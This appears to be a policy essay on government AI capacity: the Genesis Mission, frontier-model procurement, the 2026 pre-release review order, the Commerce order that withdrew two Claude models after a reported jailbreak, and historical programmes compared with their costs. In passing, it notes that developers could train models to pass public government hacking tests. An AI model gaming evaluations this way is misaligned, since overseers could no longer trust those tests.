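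Redirecting money to AI may be justified. If AI does double what a laboratory can discover, the other fields will benefit too. But the mission was only a year old in November 2026, and a wrong guess would harm research groups that take much longer than a year to rebuild.

### The Manhattan Project in reverse?

One objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is that companies now own the technology. In 1942 the government chose the goal, owned the factories and kept the product, while DuPont worked for almost no profit. In 2026 the government asks companies for access to what they have developed, and teams applying for the larger Genesis grants had to include a private partner.

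The objection is right about frontier models but less convincing about the mission as a whole, because the state also needed companies in 1942, when it had to persuade DuPont to join the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy also has things AI companies cannot easily buy, including decades of federal scientific data, experimental facilities and researchers who can tell whether an AI system's answer makes physical sense.

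Genesis also resembles OSRD more than it resembles the bomb project. It funds hundreds of teams on many problems and relies on institutions that already have the people and equipment. Like OSRD, it must settle questions of ownership. The order requires the secretary to set policies on licences, trade secrets and inventions, including inventions from AI-directed experiments.

Those policies will largely determine what public capability remains. If companies can train models on federal data and keep them, the laboratories may end up as customers who understand the technology but have to buy it. The laboratories will be able to continue after a donation ends if they keep the scientific models and the right to use them. In August the department invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Models that the laboratories can run themselves would make them less dependent on any one supplier.

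### Buying models on the supplier's terms

Most other agencies buy their frontier AI. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It committed just under $2 million, or about 1 per cent of the maximum, when it signed OpenAI's, which was an other transaction agreement. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also offered civilian agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The price made sense for companies that hoped agencies would become regular customers, but officials could learn little from it about what they would pay later.

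Companies that sell access to a model usually attach rules about its use. LBC reports in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. From February 2026 the Defense Department tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which can exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

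The department's concern was reasonable, because elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander can't depend on a tool if its maker may object halfway through an operation. But a company is also entitled to decline a sale. The ordinary remedy is to buy from someone else, which the department could do because it had three other suppliers under contract. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the attempt legally dubious.

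A state that buys a model, unlike one that builds its own, has to negotiate the supplier's terms. It needs either several suppliers or a contract that settles the permitted uses before it comes to rely on the product.

### A voluntary review before release

By the summer of 2026 the government was also influencing who could use new models and when. Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, regards the result as licensing in practice. No single measure requires a licence, but Conner argues that together the measures leave companies waiting for government approval. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published a longer version of the argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

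Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out the official process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, develops secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
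3. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, and public release may come later still. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without statutory authority.

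*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable, arguing that a later mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, and that the definition could be too narrow or the review too short.

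Early access also helps only if defenders use it well. The Council on Foreign Relations's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* notes that finding software flaws is often easier than getting everyone, particularly small organisations, to install the fixes. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, and the White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

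### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit for government records. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

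Officials acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards). David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

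The legal basis was uncertain. Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. They also cover some transfers inside the country. For example, if an American firm shows a French engineer in California a controlled design, the law can treat this as an export to France. But someone using an AI model online receives only its answers, not the model itself.

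Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two further problems. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted people from every country. The department had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The same rules exempt software in the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. This weakens a reply officials might make, that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

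On 26 June the government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, ending what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes as a fragile truce. According to 9to5Mac, Mythos 5 at first remained restricted to approved American organisations.

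Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Suspicion was natural, since the government was already fighting Anthropic in court, but Conner still accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Dario Amodei had himself argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The government used that power the same month without the outside assessment or the protection.

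### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such advance request to an American AI company. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company confirmed in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared a general release.

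OpenAI may have agreed willingly, because a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. But two weeks earlier, the same government had shown that it could shut off Anthropic's best models in one evening, which gave its request more weight.

On 3 August an official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished but the government would not publish it, even though it was unclassified. Nobody outside a small group could then tell which models it covered or how a company became a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly favour one political party or a company they had invested in. The danger is hypothetical, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

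Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's testing institute could lose some of the early access its work depends on, because of rules its staff may never have seen.

Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. If the tests were public, developers could train a model to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on chips already use public measures such as processor speed.

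### What control requires

The June letter cost the government almost nothing and had an effect that none of the Genesis grants could have had, because grants buy only what a supplier is willing to sell. The power to interrupt sales gives officials a say over when a model is released and who uses it first, even if the company would rather not wait.

That power can delay a model but cannot make a company build one that the state needs, and it does not show officials how the model works. It is also much weaker against open-weight models from other countries, which no government can recall. Using it broadly could also damage American research. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees may exclude the people who could fix the problem.

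The dispute over Fable's jailbreak shows what expertise the government needs. Someone had to reproduce the attack, judge how much it would help a real hacker, and check whether competing models could do the same. Officials who cannot do this have to choose between a company's account and its accuser's. A 30-day review leaves little time to prepare, so evaluators need working tests and secure computers before the model arrives. Britain's institute could assess Claude Mythos Preview quickly because it had spent years recruiting staff and building tests.

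The NSA is a sensible choice to lead this work because it has experienced hackers. The June order required the government's personnel office to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relied on existing budgets and left unclear what resources the testing would have. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model. Reviewing such a model would take biologists as well as computer experts.

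## How far the precedents carry over to frontier AI

People who want a large public AI effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo or Operation Warp Speed. They seldom mention the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which also had an urgent problem, a deadline and billions of dollars.

### Why famous successes mislead

Choosing cases by their outcome is a form of selection bias, and it can make any common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose governments start 30 programmes and appoint a powerful leader to 20 of them. If half the programmes succeed, with or without such a leader, 10 of the 15 successes will have had one. Someone who studies only the successes may conclude that strong leadership works, although in this example it made no difference.

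Including failures among the precedents helps. Strategic Computing, for example, had a foreign rival, a flexible agency and about a billion dollars, and still missed its main goals. But the failures people remember are unusual too, because historians rarely write about programmes that did moderately well or that a minister cancelled after a year.

The cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and there are only about a dozen well-known programmes. The Manhattan Project, SAGE and Apollo all had both a definite task and a government customer, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

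Precedents are better evidence about how an approach works than about which approach to copy. Backing several vaccines raised the chance of at least one success because they could fail for different reasons. The same reasoning applies to any technology where separate attempts can fail for different reasons, and people can check whether AI is such a technology without deciding how much it resembles a vaccine.

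### The nuclear analogy and its critics

The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. The review left out works that made no recommendations or barely engaged with a nuclear case, so it probably under-represents people who think the comparison is useless. The works fall into four areas:

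- the early development of a transformative technology, including whether secrecy can hold
- international security, including a proposal to deter any country from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure
- international institutions, especially an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites
- domestic safety rules, such as making developers show that a risk is below a set limit, as nuclear operators must.

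Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can supply concepts such as deterrence, help identify what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The differences can also be informative. For example, inspectors can account for uranium much more easily than for copies of a program, which is a good reason to monitor chips instead. Hatz also accepts that history cannot be rerun with one thing changed, that there was only one nuclear revolution, and that the records of it may be biased.

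This is a convincing defence of the analogy as a research tool. But most of the 43 works are about controlling a dangerous technology, so they are less useful to a government that wants to buy or build one.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how they were governed, and partly because they differ so much from one another. They are therefore not a representative sample of technologies.

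Vermeer's choice of precedent depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that governments can track, nuclear-style controls may suit it. If it poses little risk, the lighter governance of the Internet would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, governments could learn from genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on shared rules in the 1970s. Vermeer warns against copying the American controls on encryption, which failed to stop the software from spreading.

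In 2026 an AI ability can move from one of these scenarios to another within months. Frontier models are still expensive to build, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six or seven months. Controls that depend on the technology being scarce may not work for much longer than that. Vermeer ends by citing the scholar Matthijs Maas's warning that half of the lessons from history are wrong and that we can't tell which ones.

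In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These analogies are common in both government and research. In February 2025, for example, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks commentators have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who gives the orders, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. A president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, whereas a chief executive who releases a model may enable harm that other people do later. A race also leaves the US government little of the space and time that Gibbons wants it to have for dealing with many possible threats from AI.

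The best reply is that Gibbons also draws a lesson from the analogy. American presidents can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons uses this to show the danger of letting one executive decide whether to release a powerful model. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the bomb's makers gave much the same reasons for building something they feared as today's AI developers do. Both lessons can hold even if the technologies differ greatly. The reply works less well for political speeches, because "Manhattan Project" is more likely to make an audience think of urgency and victory than of those differences.

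Gross and Sampat want governments to learn from OSRD, but they see limits to how far its example applies. OSRD worked for armed services that would use its devices themselves, while the response to Covid-19 or climate change depends on private firms and millions of individual users. Politics was also more divided during the pandemic. Research is now more spread out, too. OSRD could choose from hundreds of firms and dozens of universities, but the United States now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 research universities. They add that it is easier to build coalitions and raise money in a crisis, partly because everyone expects the effort to end.

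Most of these limits apply to AI, though research on frontier AI is concentrated in the few companies that can build it. The lack of an agreed crisis is probably the greatest obstacle. In 1940 and 2020 governments could point to an emergency that had already begun, whereas people still disagree about how dangerous AI is and when the danger will come.

### Frontier AI beside the earlier programmes

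| Programme | Who held the knowledge | Goal | Customer | How the state bought the work | Time taken and what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Universities and companies | Dozens of weapons, devices and medicines | Armed forces | Short research contracts at cost | 7 years; two lasting laboratories |
| Manhattan Project | University scientists, including in Britain | Atomic bomb | Army | Contracts that repaid costs | 2½ years from factory approval to test; national laboratories |
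| SAGE | MIT and IBM | Air defence network | Air Force | Development and supply contracts | Complete in 1963; thousands of programmers, mostly outside government |
| Apollo | NASA and contractors | Moon landing | NASA | Contracts that NASA engineers supervised | 8 years; landings ended in 1972 |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Energy companies | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | Mainly private buyers | Price and loan guarantees | Closed after 6 years; a few plants |
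| Fifth Generation | Companies and a new institute | Computers that reason | Private buyers, who mostly stayed away | Institute and manufacturing contracts | 10 years; trained researchers |
| Strategic Computing | Universities and companies | Machine intelligence | Armed forces, with uneven interest | Research contracts | 10 years; graduates and shared tools |
| Alvey | Universities and companies | Stronger national industry | Private buyers | Half of companies' costs, all of universities' | 6 years; research links |
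| SEMATECH | Chip makers | Better manufacturing | Member companies | Public money matched by members | 9 years of federal money; consortium continued |
| Human Genome Project | Public laboratories and universities | One complete sequence | Scientists everywhere | Funding for research centres | 13 years; open data |
| Warp Speed | Drug companies and public researchers | 300 million vaccine doses | Government | Development money and advance purchases | 7 months to first dose; partnership dissolved |
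| Frontier AI in 2026 | AI companies | No agreed end point | Mainly private buyers | Subscriptions, credits and access agreements | Britain's first pre-release test within 14 months; small testing teams and shared computers |

Warp Speed is the closest match on expertise because, as in frontier AI, companies knew how to make the product. But the government was buying the vaccine for the whole country, and Moderna needed public money to finish its work. The leading AI companies already have customers and investors, so they would lose much less by turning a government down.

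AI's lack of an end point is harder to deal with. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, objects that AI is not a discrete project like a bomb or a Moon landing. Li (2025), writing in China, similarly argues in *America's Genesis Mission* that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI. Both are right about AI in general, and a goal such as leading the world in AI has no end point. But a government can still set smaller goals that it could meet or miss, such as testing every new frontier model for biological risks within 30 days.

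### What companies now spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment between July and September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the 2024 level. With SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, the total could reach $828 billion.

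| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four companies, three months of 2026 | Over $210 billion |
| Manhattan Project and Apollo together, full cost in today's money | About $180 billion |
| Warp Speed vaccines, by March 2021 | $20.5 billion |
| EU gigafactories, proposed | €20 billion |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | Over $5 billion |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, per year | £66 million |
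| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, per year | About $10 million |

The figure for the Manhattan Project and Apollo assumes that prices have risen by about half since 2008. The four companies' spending this year equals about 2.2 per cent of American GDP, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates AI spending, because the companies also build abroad and buy things such as warehouses. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's third-quarter spending. But even if only half of the four companies' spending went to AI in the United States, it would be nearly three times the $130 billion a year that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost.

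A government therefore cannot repeat 1942 by outspending everyone else, and it cannot assume that private funding will continue. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that four of the five companies spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Worry about this spending contributed to a fall in share prices on 30 October that cut the value of Nasdaq 100 companies by over $1 trillion.

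In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) sees the main difference between AI and the bomb as financial. Stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas a government that halted AI development now would have to consider savers and lenders as well as its rivals. Tooze also distrusts historical analogies because they tend to be comforting, since people who invoke the Manhattan Project know how it ended. The warning is fair, but this analogy offers little comfort because the project led to Hiroshima and an arms race.

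### A public machine that takes three years

Suppose a government decides in December 2026 to buy an AI computer, and researchers first use it in December 2029. The government fixes the size of the machine at the start. If the frontier grows by the same factor every year, the machine's relative position worsens by:

growth factor = annual growth ^ years of delay

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If these trends continue, the frontier will grow by these factors while the government waits:

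| Delay | Largest site's power capacity | AI chips sold per quarter | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 22 months, as for Isambard-AI | 4.6 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 3 years | 12 | 16 | 125 |

A machine equal to 1 per cent of a quarter's chip sales when ministers approved it would equal 0.06 per cent of a quarter's sales when it opened. The figures for training runs are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, or 64 to 216 times over three years, and Kaplan's account suggests that outside estimates of it have often been too high.

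Faster procurement would close only part of the gap. Berg and Ho expected a dollar to buy 30 per cent more computing power each year. If so, the rest of the growth in chip sales must come from buyers spending about 1.92 times as much each year, since 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.92. Over three years:

2.5³ ≈ 1.3³ × 1.92³

15.6 ≈ 2.2 × 7.1

The public machine falls behind by a factor of 2.2 because its chips are three years old, and by a factor of about 7 because everyone else is spending more. Officials can reduce the gap caused by older chips by preparing the site first and choosing the chips late. They would need a budget that nearly doubled every year to keep up with everyone else's spending.

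Most countries already cannot afford to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that, if current trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. That one computer would take more than a year and a half of a Manhattan-sized budget.

Renting would avoid much of the delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the leading AI developers use a minority of the world's AI computing power. Others use much of the rest, so a government would have to outbid them, and not every commercial data centre would be secure enough for its most sensitive tests. Even so, a testing institute could rent what it needs for ordinary work within months and keep a smaller secure machine for the sensitive tests.

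### Which lessons suit which aims

A lesson carries over only if whatever made it work before is also present now. By that standard, the six lessons people most often draw from the earlier programmes apply very unevenly to the four aims of public capability:

| Lesson | Testing models | Doing research | Using models | Building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible contracts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
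| Parallel approaches | Yes | Yes | Yes, for backup | In early experiments |
| Advance purchase | Rarely | Sometimes | For neglected products | Slightly |
| Expert in-house buyers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Necessary but not enough |
| Direct access to the head of government | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | Yes |
| Capacity built before a crisis | Yes | Yes | Partly | For staff and sites, not chips |

Flexible contracts save time when paperwork is the main cause of delay, as it often is when an agency wants to use a model or pay for research. OSRD's six-month contracts suit AI particularly well because the best supplier may change within a year. The Pentagon's small first commitment to OpenAI followed the same logic. But a quick contract can cause problems later if officials leave out something important, as FEMA did with its data rights. A flexible contract also does little for a testing institute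 whose main problem is persuading companies to grant access, or for a builder that lacks electricity and researchers.

Gross and Sampat note that OSRD used parallel approaches for its most uncertain and valuable problems. Radar developed more step by step, because engineers learned from each version how to improve the next. Commercial AI development resembles radar in this respect, and several companies are already competing in it. A government that paid for a sixth similar model would add little protection, since a flaw in the shared method could affect all six. It could add much more by funding teams that start from different assumptions to do safety research that companies neglect.

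Parallel testing is valuable for the same reason, because British and American evaluators may find different weaknesses in the same model. An agency that uses AI also needs a second supplier in case its usual model suddenly becomes unavailable, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. Parallel work is hardest when building models. A state could try many designs in small experiments, but if it divided its chips equally between five full-sized training runs, each would get only a fifth of the computing power.

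Advance purchase works when a company would not invest without a promised buyer. This was true of many vaccines and early chips, but not of general-purpose AI. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, so even a large public order for chips would be one among many. Supporters of a bigger state role have a better case for long contracts than for one-off promises. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes growing interest in combining infrastructure investment with multiyear contracts for leading AI companies. Such contracts could help a company finance a secure site that only the government would use.

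A promise to buy is most useful for products that private customers neglect, such as software that fixes flaws in old hospital systems, or models for languages with few speakers. It could also reward safety research, but only if officials can write a test that a weak method would fail. If investors lost confidence, companies short of cash would value a government's promise to buy much more. Vermeer suggests that where AI poses little risk, governments could sustain research through such a downturn.

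Expert buyers are useful for all four aims, and for testing they are most of what a government needs. Without them, an agency cannot tell whether a cheaper model is good enough, and a research programme cannot judge what to fund. Their knowledge is hard to keep current. Bell's point that officials learn by developing something is a good argument for occasionally training a modest public model, even one that cannot compete. Training a model like Apertus would occupy Isambard-AI for about a month and teach staff things they cannot learn from testing finished models. It would not teach them the companies' secret methods, so in-house expertise is only a start for a state that wants to build at the frontier.

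Direct access to a president or prime minister helps most when the obstacle is another part of government. Bush used it to get past rival offices, and it helped Britain's taskforce hire a team in one summer. A state that wanted to build frontier models would need the same backing to obtain land, power and chips quickly. But a prime minister cannot reorganise thousands of offices that use AI, just as Warp Speed's leaders could not vaccinate the country from Washington. Researchers may even suffer from too much attention if politicians want results on an electoral timetable. Access can also end when the person who granted it leaves office, and it needs outside checks because it concentrates power in the way that worries Gibbons.

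The case for building capacity before a crisis is strongest for testing, as Britain's quick assessment of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Research also benefits from knowledge built up earlier, as the mRNA vaccines did. An agency that plans to use AI can prepare by organising its data and agreeing on rules, but much of what it learns about one model may not apply to the next.

A government could secure land, buildings and power connections early and buy chips only when it needs them, since chips have to be replaced sooner. Google, for example, expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Even good preparation can be for the wrong danger, as it was with SAGE. The American review set up in June 2026 tests models only for hacking, so it could miss other dangers.
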